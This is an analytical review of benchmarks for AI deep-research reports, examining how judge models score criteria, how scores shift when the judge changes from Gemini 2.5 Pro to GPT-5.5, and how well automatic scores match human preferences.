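Google announced that it would retire Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2026. Du and colleagues replaced it with GPT-5.5 as the judge for RACE, the report-quality score in the first DeepResearch Bench. During the changeover, they used a separate leaderboard for each judge so that people would not compare scores from different judges.

The leaderboard for Li and colleagues' test now also has marks from GPT-5.5 for five of the original systems, and *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* reproduces these marks. All five totals are 2.0 to 4.9 points lower than before. The average drop is 2.2 points on recall, 5.0 on analysis and 8.6 on presentation. The order of the five systems is the same on recall, analysis and the total, but changes on presentation. The change of judge model may not explain the whole drop, because the new marking used only text. It left out reports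 that existed only as PDFs and ignored images in Word files, which could easily affect presentation marks.

The weighting example also depends on the judge model. With GPT-5.5 as the judge and equal weights, o3 stays ahead of Gemini 3 Pro, 55.97 to 55.14. Gemini 3 Pro would overtake o3 only if presentation counted for more than half of the total.

In September 2026, Meituan published results for its own system and three commercial products, also using GPT-5.5 as the judge. The table compares them with o3, as scored by GPT-5.5, and with DuMate.

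| System | Judge model | Recall | Analysis | Presentation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 (2025) | GPT-5.5 | 38.05 | 46.37 | 83.49 | 43.00 |
| Gemini (3.7 Flash) | GPT-5.5 | 41.75 | 51.28 | 84.81 | 46.72 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.6 Sol) | GPT-5.5 | 41.97 | 52.26 | 86.98 | 47.16 |
| Claude (Opus 5) | GPT-5.5 | 44.37 | 51.15 | 81.02 | 48.18 |
| LongCat | GPT-5.5 | 46.42 | 60.69 | 83.13 | 51.35 |
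| DuMate | Probably Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.58 | 71.70 | 89.89 | 61.95 |

LongCat's biggest advantage is on analysis, where it leads ChatGPT by more than eight points. Claude ranks second on the total among the four systems Meituan scored because of its recall. If the three parts are weighted equally, Claude comes last with 58.85, behind ChatGPT (60.40) and Gemini (59.28). The number of reports Meituan scored varies between systems, so gaps of a point or less are not reliable.

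OpenAI's system improved by about 4.2 points between the o3 and 2026 versions if GPT-5.5 marks both. Comparing the 2026 score with o3's original score of 45.40 gives an improvement of less than two points.

The DuMate score has the opposite problem. *DuMate-DeepResearch* appeared in June and followed Li and colleagues' official marking procedure, whose default judge was then Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its total of 61.95, an average over three runs, should therefore be compared with the first set of scores, not with LongCat's 51.35. If judging by GPT-5.5 lowered DuMate's score by as much as that of the worst-affected older system, DuMate would still score about 57, but the drop was measured on weaker systems and may not be the same for a stronger one.

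DuMate came first of the 13 systems on recall and analysis and eighth on presentation. Its developers attribute the two first places to its planning and repeated searching. An outer agent plans the research and sends difficult sub-questions to search agents, each of which can search up to ten times. The developers' explanation is plausible, but they tested individual components on the first DeepResearch Bench, which has different parts. NVIDIA's AIQ system had the highest presentation score of the 13, at 93.15, and came fifth overall with 54.50.

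None of the eight systems in the first results from Li and colleagues met half of the criteria. Five of the 13 systems in Baidu's report did. All five are newer than the original eight, and Gemini 2.5 Pro probably marked them. Of the nine systems that GPT-5.5 marked in Meituan's report, only LongCat met half. The highest score on Mercor's leaderboard, which leaves out two of the tasks, is 56.1%.

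### DRACO and other ways to divide a report

*DRACO* (2026) is a test from Perplexity with four parts and about 39 criteria per task.

| Part in DRACO | Criteria per task | Closest part in Li and colleagues' test |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 20.5 | Recall |
| Breadth and depth of analysis | 8.6 | Analysis, with some of recall |
| Presentation quality | 5.6 | Presentation |
| Citation quality | 4.8 | Presentation |

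The names of DRACO's categories can mislead. Its accuracy criteria are mostly facts that a report must state correctly, so the accuracy score is closer to recall than to the share of a report's claims that are true. On average, only 0.4 accuracy criteria per task penalize an error. Presentation also means something different in DRACO than in Li and colleagues' test, since it includes an objective tone and about a third of its criteria penalize faults. OpenAI's o3 system scored 63% on presentation in DRACO and 89% in Li and colleagues' test.

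Perplexity's researchers started with 1,000 English queries from users who had been unhappy with an earlier answer. A language model removed personal information and made the queries more specific, and the researchers kept 100. Specialists such as doctors and lawyers then wrote the criteria with a model's help and weighted each one. The scoring formula is the same as in ResearchRubrics, but without partial credit and with a minimum score of zero.

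The penalty for a dangerous medical recommendation can be 500 points. An average medical task has about 29 positive criteria worth at most 20 points each, so one such recommendation would reduce an otherwise perfect report to 15% at best. Li and colleagues' test has no comparable penalty, so a report that met every criterion and also recommended a lethal dose would keep full marks on all three parts. Separate scores don't solve this, because a reader can still overlook one dangerous error among many good marks.

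DRACO also shows that systems with similar totals can differ on the separate parts. Claude Opus 4.6 with search tools scored 59.8 overall and Gemini's deep-research system scored 59.0. Claude scored higher on accuracy (by 3.0 points) and citations (by 4.7), while Gemini scored higher on breadth and depth (by 2.6) and presentation (by 13.3). The weights of individual criteria made less difference, since counting every criterion equally left all seven systems in the same order.

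Perplexity's own system came first with 70.5, which calls for some caution, although the choice of tasks worked against it. The researchers started from queries that had gone badly on Perplexity and revised any task on which its system scored above 90%. The scores also depend heavily on the judge model. The 70.5 came with Gemini 3 Pro as the judge, and the same system scored 50.4 with GPT-5.2 and 75.5 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI's o3 system leads Claude Opus 4.5 by 5.4 points with the Gemini judge and trails it by 9.3 with the Claude judge, so the order of the systems isn't quite stable across all three judges, as *DRACO* describes it.

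The most useful feature of DRACO's division is its separate score for citations. Sharma and colleagues also score references separately, as one of six categories in ResearchRubrics. When Meituan ran ResearchRubrics, Gemini's system scored 33% on citations, while the other three scored between 64% and 67%. Gemini's system came second of the four, with 85%, on Li and colleagues' presentation criteria, which are supposed to cover references. The tasks are different, but the gap on citations is large enough to matter to anyone who has to check a report, and the three part scores don't show it.

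Evaluators could divide the scoring further. *DRBench Pro* splits coverage into breadth and depth, and Perplexity's Sonar Reasoning Pro scored 41% on breadth and 50% on depth. But each new part has fewer criteria, which makes its score less certain and more sensitive to how reviewers assign criteria to parts. DRACO's citation score, for example, depends on fewer than five criteria per task.

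## Whether a model judge marks criteria as people do

Scoring a full set of reports on Li and colleagues' test takes 9,430 yes-or-no decisions. People can't make that many for every new system, so Li and colleagues compared judge models with human annotators on ten reports and used the best model to score the rest.

### The marking procedure

The marking program sends the judge model the report, the task, the details of the source article and up to 50 criteria at a time. An average task has about 71 criteria, so marking it takes two passes, each with the whole report. For each criterion, the judge model returns a mark, a brief reason and the sentences in the report that support the mark.

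For the criterion on Peter van Mensch's birth, for example, the model judge might return a mark of 1, a reason (the report gives both the year and the nationality) and the sentence containing them. A mark of 0 comes with a reason but no quotation. Wrong passes are therefore easier to find than wrong fails, because a person can check a pass by reading the quoted sentence but has to search the whole report to confirm a fail.

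The file type also affects what the judge model receives. The program that Li and colleagues published attaches a PDF as it is, divides a Word file into text, tables and images, and sends Markdown and web pages as plain text. The same report could therefore get different presentation marks in different formats. Few reports should reach the default limit of 150,000 characters, which is more than 20,000 English words.

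### Ten reports marked by people

The ten reports came from several systems and covered different tasks and four file formats. Human annotators marked them against the criteria, and three models then marked the same reports in batches of 50.

| Judge model | Accuracy (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.75 | 89.57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.45 | 79.79 |
| GPT-5 | 88.36 | 78.28 |

Accuracy is the share of a judge model's marks that match the annotators' marks. A model that marked every criterion as failed would still be 60% accurate on reports that meet 40% of the criteria. F1 guards against this, because the same model would score zero on passes. Li and colleagues chose Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came first on both measures, as their judge.

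The specific wording of the criteria probably helps judge models agree with people. In LongJudgeBench, judge models scored broad qualities and matched people much less often, although that test measured agreement differently.

Li and colleagues most likely calculated F1 for each report and averaged the results, in which case one or two reports with few passes could account for much of the large gap in F1. If they had calculated F1 from all the marks together, the figures would contradict each other. Gemini 2.5 Pro's two figures would mean that it and the annotators agreed in passing about 35% of the criteria, while GPT-5's would mean that it and the annotators agreed in passing only 21%. GPT-5 would then have wrongly failed at least 14% of the criteria, which is more than its total error rate of 11.64%.

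Ten reports of average size have about 710 criteria. The margin of error for accuracy would be about two percentage points either way if the marks were independent, but it is larger because a badly organized report or an unfamiliar subject can cause several errors on the same report. Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead over GPT-5 in accuracy is about 24 marks.

The sample is large enough to rule out a 25% error rate for the judge model, but too small to show how accuracy varies between languages, subjects or systems, or whether Gemini 2.5 Pro marks reports from Google more generously. It contains only about 57 presentation criteria and 128 analysis criteria, so the overall accuracy of 91.75% depends mostly on the recall criteria. The judge could be considerably less accurate on analysis without changing that figure much.

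Li and colleagues used the same ten reports to choose the judge model and to measure its accuracy, which tends to make the chosen model look slightly more accurate than it is. But they also treated the annotators' marks as correct, without reporting how often annotators agreed with one another. Some of the judge model's apparent errors may therefore be the annotators' mistakes, which would make its measured accuracy too low.

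### How many criteria to mark at once

Marking fewer criteria at a time might help the judge model mark each one more accurately, but it requires sending the report to the model more times. Li and colleagues tried five batch sizes with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the same ten reports.

| Criteria per pass | Cost per task | Accuracy (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | $0.20 | 90.80 | 87.06 |
| 80 | $0.21 | 91.47 | 88.36 |
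| 50 | $0.25 | 91.75 | 89.57 |
| 10 | $0.48 | 92.29 | 89.37 |
| 5 | $0.83 | 90.39 | 85.66 |

The paper uses batches of 50 criteria, which had the best F1. Batches of ten were slightly more accurate but cost almost twice as much. With batches of five, an average task takes 15 passes, and marking one system on all 132 tasks costs about $110 instead of $33. Batches of five were also the least accurate, which is surprising if smaller batches make the work easier.

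Some of these differences may be due to chance, because a judge model doesn't always give the same mark twice. In *FinResearchBench II*, Luan, Sun and colleagues (2026) had a judge model mark a sample of financial reports three times with identical instructions. The three marks were not all the same on 9.0% of 6,625 decisions. The rate was 10.0% for criteria on insight and 6.9% for those on following instructions, so decisions that required more interpretation were less stable.

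When three yes-or-no marks disagree, two match and one differs, so any two runs would disagree on about 6% of decisions, or 43 of 710. If those changes were random, they would typically move the measured accuracy by about one percentage point, which is more than the differences between batches of 80, 50 and 10. The lower accuracy with batches of five might be real, but repeating the test could also reverse it. Cost is therefore a better reason than accuracy to prefer batches of 50 to batches of 10.

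*LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* also warns that the same content can receive different marks. Its tests of individual components used one set of marks per report, so they don't measure this variation.

### Six wrong marks in a report

An accuracy of 91.75% means an error rate of 8.25%. On 71 criteria, this is about six wrong marks. Their effect on the total depends on their direction:

measured score = true score + (wrong passes - wrong fails) / criteria.

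Suppose a report really meets 30 of its 71 criteria.

| Wrong passes | Wrong fails | Criteria marked as met | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30 | 42.3% |
| 6 | 0 | 36 | 50.7% |
| 3 | 3 | 30 | 42.3% |
| 0 | 6 | 24 | 33.8% |

Six errors in the same direction move the total score by more than eight points, while three wrong passes and three wrong fails cancel out. Errors that cancel in the total may still change the scores for the three parts. If the wrong passes are all in recall and the wrong fails are all in analysis, recall rises by about six points and analysis falls by 23.

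Across the whole test, the same error rate would produce about 780 wrong marks. If each were equally likely to be a wrong pass or a wrong fail, they would mostly cancel out, and the total would usually be off by no more than 0.6 points. If two thirds were wrong passes, the total would be nearly three points too high, and adding more tasks would not reduce the error. Such a bias matters little when comparing systems if it affects them all equally, but it does affect claims about the absolute score, such as whether a system meets half of the criteria.

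Li and colleagues give no breakdown of wrong passes and wrong fails, so the direction of the bias is unknown. Even a judge model without a general tendency to be strict or lenient can distort the scores. Suppose it makes mistakes on 8.25% of the criteria that a report meets and on 8.25% of those that it doesn't. A system with a true score of 50% still gets 50%, because its errors balance. A system with a true score of 30% has more unmet criteria that the judge model can wrongly pass, so it gets

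0.30 × 0.9175 + 0.70 × 0.0825 ≈ 33.3%.

The true gap of 20 points shrinks to 16.7. Random errors therefore make good and bad systems score more alike, even when they don't change their ranking.

### How well people agree with each other

People would also make some of these mistakes. Luan and colleagues ran a larger comparison of 4,052 decisions on Chinese financial questions. Three analysts with about ten years' experience marked every item, as did GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro. The criteria covered comprehensiveness, insight, instruction-following and readability.

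| Comparison | Average agreement | Average Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A model and an analyst | 84.8% | 0.694 |
| Two analysts | 81.1% | 0.622 |

On these figures, a model agreed with an analyst slightly more often than another analyst did. The model-human kappa is close to the 0.71 between the two judge models in Wang and colleagues' test of financial reports. When Luan and colleagues took the majority mark from each group of three, agreement between the groups rose to 90.4%, with a kappa of 0.81. This suggests that using three judge models removes some individual errors, but it roughly triples the cost.

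The models' advantage over people may be smaller than the table suggests. All three analysts gave the same mark on 3,112 of the 4,052 items. If every item had three yes-or-no marks, that would put the average agreement between two analysts at 84.5%, not 81.1%. Missing marks or a different way of counting might explain the discrepancy. At 84.5%, analysts would agree with one another almost exactly as often as they agreed with the models, which would still be a good result for the models.

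The analysts disagreed more often when the models did. They agreed with one another 83% of the time when the three models agreed, but 40% of the time when the models split. When both groups were unanimous, they gave the same mark 98.7% of the time. Luan and colleagues therefore select criteria without further help from people, keeping a criterion only if all three models agree on all ten reports for that question. Of 14,450 candidates, 3,687 passed.

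This method makes marking more consistent by removing the criteria that are hardest to mark, which may include some of the most important ones. Unanimity also doesn't prove that a mark is right, since three models unanimously contradicted three analysts on 38 items. Li and colleagues keep difficult criteria unless a reviewer finds a fault in them. Their judge model was 91.75% accurate, which would correspond to a kappa of about 0.83 if the model and the annotators each passed 40% of the criteria. This is higher than the 0.694 for financial reports, perhaps because most of Li and colleagues' criteria state a particular fact to look for.

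### Two marks or three

Li and colleagues give no partial credit, but ResearchRubrics lets a report partly satisfy a criterion. Sharma and colleagues tested whether partial credit makes automatic marking less reliable. Nine experts marked 303 reports, three for each prompt, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro marked the same reports. For the two-level version of the marking, Sharma and colleagues counted "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied".

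They measured agreement with macro F1, which averages the F1 for each possible mark. The score was between 0.72 and 0.76 with two levels and between 0.53 and 0.57 with three. They conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity, but part of the difference comes from the measure. If all marks were equally common, random guessing would score about 0.50 with two levels and 0.33 with three, and the judge models beat those baselines by similar amounts. Merging two of the three marks also removes every disagreement about which of the two applies, even if the judge model understands the criterion no better.

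Partial credit raised the score of Gemini's system by 6.2 points, OpenAI's by 6.7 and Perplexity's by 7.9, without changing their order. Yes-or-no marking therefore seems adequate for ranking these systems, although it gives a nearly complete answer the same mark as no answer. This matters less when each criterion checks only one thing, as Li and colleagues intend.

The comparison also gives less reason than the ten-report test to prefer Gemini 2.5 Pro as a judge. With two levels, Gemini's macro F1 was only 0.002 to 0.028 higher than GPT-5's, depending on which system wrote the reports. The tests use different criteria and different versions of F1, but Sharma and colleagues used about 30 times as many reports.

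The wording of the criteria affected agreement more than the choice of judge model did. Adding short examples, such as the name of a relevant study or policy, raised two-level agreement by 0.01 to 0.03. Having a language model rewrite and expand the criteria lowered it by about 0.2. The rewriting may have changed what some criteria required, so a judge model could apply the new wording correctly and still disagree with the experts. This is another reason for people to check criteria that a model has drafted.

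Judge models and experts disagreed at a slightly higher rate on criteria about references or synthesizing information than on other kinds. They agreed more often on essential criteria than on optional ones, so a simple count of disagreements may exaggerate their effect on a weighted score.

### When the judge model changes

When Google announced that it would retire Gemini 2.5 Pro, Du and colleagues tested three models to replace it as the judge for the first DeepResearch Bench, using 200 reports that people had already scored. Averaged over four measures of agreement with people, GPT-5.5 scored 71.8%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 70.6% and Claude Opus 4.7 70.1%. Du and colleagues put agreement between people at 68.8%.

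This supports using GPT-5.5 for RACE, which scores whole reports, but it is weak evidence that the model marks Li and colleagues' yes-or-no criteria accurately. Their own ten-report test of judges included the older GPT-5, which came last, but not GPT-5.5. The LongCat developers nevertheless used GPT-5.5 for both RACE and Li and colleagues' criteria.

The new judge model also changed the gaps between systems. On Li and colleagues' test, OpenAI's o3 system lost 2.4 points and Perplexity's lost 4.9, so the gap between them grew from 6.8 points to more than nine. Subtracting a fixed amount from the old scores would therefore not make them comparable with the new ones. Some of the change may come from the text-only marking rather than from GPT-5.5.

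The lower scores don't show which judge model is more accurate. GPT-5.5 may be right to fail criteria that Gemini 2.5 Pro passed, or it may be failing criteria that the reports meet. To find out, people would have to mark a sample of the reports on which the two models disagree.

How much the judge model affects the ranking depends partly on the criteria. When Luan and colleagues removed each of their three judge models in turn and selected the criteria again, only two of the ten systems swapped places, and their scores were almost identical. But their method keeps only criteria on which the remaining judge models agree, which favours a stable result. In DRACO, which has no such filter, changing the judge model reversed the order of some systems.

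A safer way to compare systems over time is to keep the original reports and have the new judge model mark them again. Du and colleagues promised to do this for the results in their original paper, but other developers had to resubmit their reports to stay on the new leaderboard. Re-marking puts old and new systems on the same scale, but each change of judge still requires a new comparison with human marks to show whether the marking has become more accurate.

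## Whether the scores match human judgements of whole reports

Even if a judge model marks every criterion correctly, a report can score higher than one that readers find more useful. In the sample task on Peter van Mensch, 38 of the 89 criteria each require one publication. Suppose one report lists every publication in order but has little on his ideas. It meets 48 recall criteria, four analysis criteria and all three presentation criteria, so it scores 55 out of 89, or 62%. A second report explains his life and theories well but omits the list of works. It meets 29 recall criteria, 17 analysis criteria and one presentation criterion, so it scores 53%. A reader who wanted to understand van Mensch would probably choose the second report.

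When Li and colleagues tested judge models on ten reports, they checked the marks but did not compare the scores with people's preferences between whole reports. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) surveyed 17 tests of research reports, including the one they study. Only six had been checked this way, and DeepResearch Bench II was not one of them.

### CompareDR: 80 pairs of reports

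Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) later made this comparison in *CompareDR*, using 40 tasks from three existing tests. They took 22 tasks from DeepResearch Bench II, 12 from ResearchRubrics and six from the first DeepResearch Bench. For each task, they selected two pairs of reports. Some pairs had similar automatic scores and others had very different ones. A reviewer read each pair without knowing which systems had written the reports or how any judge model had scored them, then chose the better report or declared a tie.

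Wu and colleagues then checked how often four automatic methods made the same choice:

- The original method scores each report as the task's own test prescribes, and the higher score wins.
- In direct comparison, a judge model reads both reports and decides which is better.
- OpenRS, an existing method, has a judge model write criteria for that particular pair and compare the reports on each one.
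- The mixed method, which is their own, scores each report separately on some criteria and compares the two reports on others.

The mixed method has 1,099 criteria, which people reviewed before the test. For 776 of them, the judge model grades one report from 1 to 5. For the other 323, it compares two reports on a five-step scale from clearly worse to clearly better, then repeats the comparison with their order swapped. A program maps each report's claims and the links between them so that the judge model can find the relevant passages. It also looks up some important claims on the web.

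| Method | Matches out of 80 | Agreement | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 69 | 86.25% | 77.5–93.75% |
| Direct comparison | 67 | 83.75% | 76.25–91.25% |
| OpenRS | 63 | 78.75% | 68.75–87.5% |
| Original | 51 | 63.75% | 52.5–73.75% |

The original methods did clearly worse than direct comparison. Inconsistent choices by the reviewer can't fully explain this, because direct comparison matched the same reviewer's choices 84% of the time. The mixed method beat direct comparison by only two pairs, which could easily be chance. For predicting which report this reviewer would prefer, the more elaborate methods may be no better than asking a good model to choose.

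The 64% figure (51 of 80 pairs) combines three tests, and Wu and colleagues do not report them separately. Li and colleagues' tasks account for 44 of the pairs, and their method could have matched anywhere from 15 of those (34%) to all 44. The combined result is a reason to doubt that their total score predicts preference, but it doesn't measure how well the score predicts it.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the scoring method, because the judge models differed. GPT-5.5 made the direct comparisons, while the original methods used a mixture of judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro for ResearchRubrics. When Wu and colleagues used only the criteria that apply to a single report, with GPT-5.5 as the judge, agreement was 77.5%. Scoring reports one at a time can therefore match the reviewer fairly well. They adapted 700 of their 1,099 criteria from the original tests, which suggests that many of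 the original requirements were useful. The improvement could come from the judge model, the selection and rewording of the criteria, the five-point grades or the weights. Wu and colleagues set the weight of each quality in advance, whereas in Li and colleagues' method it depended on the number of criteria.

The mixed method identified none of the seven ties the reviewer declared. F1 averaged over the three possible outcomes is 0.60 for the mixed method and 0.59 for the original methods, so the original methods probably identified some of the ties.

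The human judgements are a weak basis for comparison. Only one reviewer judged each pair, so it is unknown how often a second would have agreed. The reviewers were members of the project team. They also received definitions of the five qualities that the mixed method scores, which may have biased them towards methods that use the same definitions.

Several of the researchers work at Meituan, which makes LongCat, one of the systems compared. In the main results, LongCat scored 82.6, just behind ChatGPT's 83.1. But the 80 pairs used in the human check came from an earlier set of reports, in which LongCat scored 68.8 and the other systems scored about the same as in the main results. The human check therefore doesn't cover the reports that earned LongCat its 82.6.

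### 119 edited reports

Wu and colleagues also tested whether the methods notice when a report gets better or worse. For one report from each of the 40 tasks, they planned three edited versions: one better, one worse and one changed but equally good. Three people reviewed the plans, an AI agent rewrote the reports, and a further human review confirmed the direction of each change. One of the 120 edited reports has no score from the original methods, which leaves 119.

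| Method | Improved (of 40) | Worse (of 40) | Equivalent (of 39) | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 32 | 19 | 26 | 64.7% |
| Same criteria, one report at a time | 6 | 14 | 29 | 41.2% |
| RACE | 12 | 20 | 17 | 41.2% |
| Original | 21 | 16 | 6 | 36.1% |

The original methods were right for 36.1% of the reports, hardly better than the 33.6% they would have got by answering "improved" every time. On the 80 reports whose quality had changed, they got 37 right, compared with 32 for RACE. They did worse on the equivalent reports, wrongly reporting a change in 33 of 39.

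Random variation in the marks could explain much of this. A judge model that changes 6% of its marks between runs, as one did on Luan and colleagues' financial reports, would change about four marks on an average task. The total would then change on most tasks even if the report stayed the same. For each method, Wu and colleagues also chose how large a score difference counts as a change based on what worked best on these same reports, so all four results are somewhat inflated.

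The edits mostly changed the analysis, the wording of claims, the synthesis and the presentation, while keeping the facts and topics the same. Most of Li and colleagues' criteria concern recall, and a report should get the same mark on a recall criterion before and after such an edit. If an edit turns an overconfident conclusion into a careful one, a perfect recall score won't change. The low result shows that the original totals are a poor guide to improvements in argument and writing. It doesn't show whether the totals would fall if someone removed ten required facts, because none of the edits was meant to do that.

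Wu and colleagues also checked whether each method detected a change in the specific quality that an edit targeted. The methods differed most on readability, where the mixed method was right in 84% of 25 judgements and scoring the same criteria one report at a time was right in 24%. Both used the same judge model, so the difference probably comes from comparing reports instead of grading them alone. The gap was much smaller for reasoning (57% against 48%), and separate grading did slightly better on evidence (50% against 44%).

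Neither readability figure comes from the original tests. But if a judge model can hardly tell whether a report has become easier to read when it sees one version at a time, that could help explain why presentation scores bunch near the top. When comparing two reports, some judge models favour whichever comes first. In a pilot study, Gemini 2.5 Pro reversed 20 of its readability verdicts when the order changed, and in all 20 cases it had picked the first report both times.

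### How much agreement to expect

A figure like 64% is hard to interpret without knowing how well people agree with one another and how similar the reports are. Hwang and colleagues studied both with ScholarQA-CS2, a test in which systems use published papers to answer computer science questions. Its score averages four measures: how many of the expected points a report covers, how much of the report is relevant, how many of its claims are fully supported by citations, and how many of its citations support the claims they are attached to.

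Five experts ranked reports from six systems on 200 questions. They compared three reports at a time, and two experts ranked each set. The two gave the same verdict on only 55% of pairs of reports. In many of the disagreements, one expert declared a tie and the other did not. Hwang and colleagues report 82.9% agreement with half credit for these cases, but half credit could raise 55% to at most 77.5%, so they probably gave full credit. The automatic score matched an expert's verdict on 51.6% of pairs, close to the rate at which the experts agreed with each other.

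The automatic ranking agreed with the experts' ranking better for the six systems (Kendall's tau 0.40) than for individual reports (0.25). Averaging over many questions removes some of the noise, so a test can rank systems reasonably well and still be a poor guide to which of two reports is better. With only six systems, one unusual case has a large effect on tau. Leaving out the research assistant Elicit, which came fifth in the experts' ranking and second in the automatic one, raised tau for systems to 0.70.

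Agreement also depends on which systems are compared. When Hwang and colleagues compared only the two best systems, the automatic score matched the experts on 43% of pairs. When they compared the best system with the worst, it matched them on 84%. The experts also agreed with each other more often when comparing the best and worst systems (73%) than the two best (55%). A test maker can therefore get a high agreement figure just by including a weak system, and the 64% for the original methods in CompareDR might have been quite different with other pairs.

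To check individual measures, Hwang and colleagues had experts rate reports on the same qualities as the judge model. "Near experts" chose questions close to their field, while "deep experts" wrote questions about topics they knew very well, often from their own research. The table shows how often each automatic score favoured the same report as the expert's overall preference, and as the expert's rating of that quality.

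| Automatic score | Near experts: preference | Near experts: same quality | Deep experts: preference | Deep experts: same quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all four | 65.0% | 66.7% | 57.3% | 58.7% |
| Coverage of expected points | 25.0% | 58.3% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Relevance | 31.7% | 43.3% | 22.7% | 54.7% |
| Claims fully supported | 43.3% | 63.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Citations that support | 53.3% | 50.0% | 49.3% | 50.7% |

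Coverage is Hwang and colleagues' closest measure to Li and colleagues' information recall. It agreed with the near experts' preferences on only a quarter of pairs, but with their ratings of coverage on 58%. A recall score can therefore be a fair measure of recall and still fail to predict which report people prefer.

Near experts agreed with the judge model on the overall score 65% of the time, and deep experts 57%. This is only weak evidence that expertise lowers agreement, because the groups judged just 60 and 75 pairs respectively, and one of the systems was different. A follow-up on 151 disagreements about relevance gives some idea of the cause. Both groups stood by their own answer about equally often, in 15% to 17% of cases. Otherwise, near experts were more likely to accept the judge model's answer, while deep experts were more likely to call the difference a matter of opinion. A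 judge model that agrees well with generalists may therefore be a worse guide to what specialists think.

One expert's preferences followed relevance and coverage most closely, while another gave much more weight to whether citations supported the claims, so no single total score could match both.

### From marks to a score

The van Mensch example depends on how the marks are added up, which *DRBench Pro* tests directly. Its criteria come from trees of linked Wikipedia articles. Each task has ten main branches with about 31 criteria each, and 80% of the criteria concern the most remote links, three steps from the main topic. The unweighted share of criteria met therefore depends mostly on remote details, much as Li and colleagues' total depends mostly on recall.

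Three experts rated each of 72 reports, written by six systems on 12 tasks, from 1 to 10 for overall quality. They did not know which system wrote a report or how it had scored. The researchers combined one set of criterion marks in several ways and compared each result with the experts' average ratings. The plain share had a Kendall's tau of 0.51. Giving equal weight to each of the three distances from the main topic raised it to 0.62, and the full weighted score reached 0.75. Ignoring ties, these figures mean that the plain share ordered about 75% of pairs of reports as the experts did, and the full weighted score about 88%.

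The weighted score, which combines breadth and depth, gives more credit for the main connections. If a report explains how a branch relates to the main topic but covers none of the details below it, the breadth part gives it 0.6 for that branch, while a plain share gives it one mark out of 31, or about 0.03. A report that covers the important connections can therefore score higher than one that includes more details.

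No mark changed between these calculations, so the improvement came entirely from the weights. More accurate marking would not have fixed the plain share. Li and colleagues could not necessarily adopt the same weights, because their criteria do not form a tree and because the experts here were also rating breadth and depth, which the weighted score measures. But reviewers could mark a few criteria per task as essential, as Sharma and colleagues did in ResearchRubrics, and check whether the new totals match expert ratings better.

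### When judges depart from the criteria

If direct comparison matches readers so well, an evaluator might drop the criteria altogether. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 331 sets of two, three or four reports, without giving the models the original criteria. The models did much better when they compared reports than when they scored each one separately, and on pairs they were right about 25 percentage points more often on average. When they graded a report alone, they tended to give it 80 or 85 whatever its quality.

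The answers counted as right came from the scores of two existing tests, ResearcherBench and the first DeepResearch Bench. Three people with or studying for doctorates then checked them with the original criteria in front of them. They agreed on 63% of the sets at first and about 85% after discussion, and they dropped the sets they couldn't settle. A model can therefore lose a mark for preferring a report that the criteria undervalue.

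Liu and colleagues examined 52 sets that at least two of three widely used models had got wrong:

| Type of error | Share | What the judge model did |
|---|---|---|
| Different priorities | 63.5% | Judged the reports on qualities that the criteria do not cover |
| Missing knowledge | 7.7% | Rejected a true fact as false |
| Poor sourcing | 7.7% | Overlooked missing or invented references |
| Length and structure | 7.7% | Took headings, diagrams or length for depth |
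| Other | 13.5% | Gave no reasoning |

In one example of different priorities, two reports addressed whether small language models learn better from reinforcement learning or from distillation, in which a larger model teaches a smaller one. The criteria gave a lot of weight to explaining why distillation works better, so the "correct" report scored 56 and its rival 33. All three models chose the rival, which had newer research and experimental results and cited 32 different sources, while the "correct" report relied on one paper and one blog. Many human readers would have made the same choice. Liu and colleagues treat such a case as an error by the judge, whereas Wu and colleagues would see it as a flaw in the criteria.

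Other examples are clear errors. Two models labelled the box-office takings of the film *Nezha 2* a fabrication because they misread the Chinese unit for a hundred million as a billion. Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred a report with no references because the report gave precise figures, such as a 60.82% cut in power use, even though the model also wrote that the research named in the report might not be real.

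### Preference as a standard

Human preference may be a poor standard for judging Li and colleagues' method, because readers may reward polish over accuracy. Errors like Gemini's make this plausible, although they only show what misleads models. If people and models are impressed by the same things, direct comparison would match human choices well even when both prefer the less accurate report.

Huang and colleagues' specialists missed many planted errors even though their task was to check individual claims, and somebody choosing between two long reports is unlikely to do better. The web checks in CompareDR found real faults, such as a Gemini report on removing alcohol from wine that described one machine and cited a study of another. But the mixed method matched the reviewer on 69 of 80 pairs both with and without these checks. This suggests that the reviewer's choices did not depend heavily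 on such faults, although the checks cover only a few claims per report and there were only 11 mismatches left to correct.

Appearance may also have affected the experts' rankings in Hwang and colleagues' study. The team put all the reports into the same format to prevent bias, and they suspect that this partly explains why the experts ranked Elicit so low. Elicit's content may also have contributed, because another group of 15 researchers often reported confusion about its claims in a follow-up study of citations.

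Other evidence suggests that experts respond to more than polish. The weighted score in *DRBench Pro* depends only on whether a report covers the required knowledge, but it still closely followed the experts' ratings of overall quality. Hwang and colleagues' near and deep experts seem to have cared about sources, since the two citation measures matched their preferences better than coverage or relevance did.

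None of these studies tests the reply directly. A direct test would have readers compare pairs of reports without knowing that the better-written one is less accurate. Until someone runs such a test, readers' preferences are reasonable evidence of which report people find useful, but weak evidence of which one is correct.

How much the mismatch matters therefore depends on what the score is for. The 64% should worry a customer who uses the total to predict which system's reports readers will like more than a developer who wants to know whether a system finds more of the required facts, because preference is not a good test of fact-finding. Hwang and colleagues recommend using preferences to check rankings of systems, and expert ratings of each quality to check the separate measures. To check the separate measures in Li and colleagues' test this way, experts would have to rate recall, analysis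 and presentation separately on a large set of reports.

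## How far one article can serve as the standard

Li and colleagues' test scores each report against a single published article. In their drafting instructions, they say they want a system to produce content "as similar as possible to the human article" or to part of it. A high score therefore means that the system covered what one author or team chose to cover.

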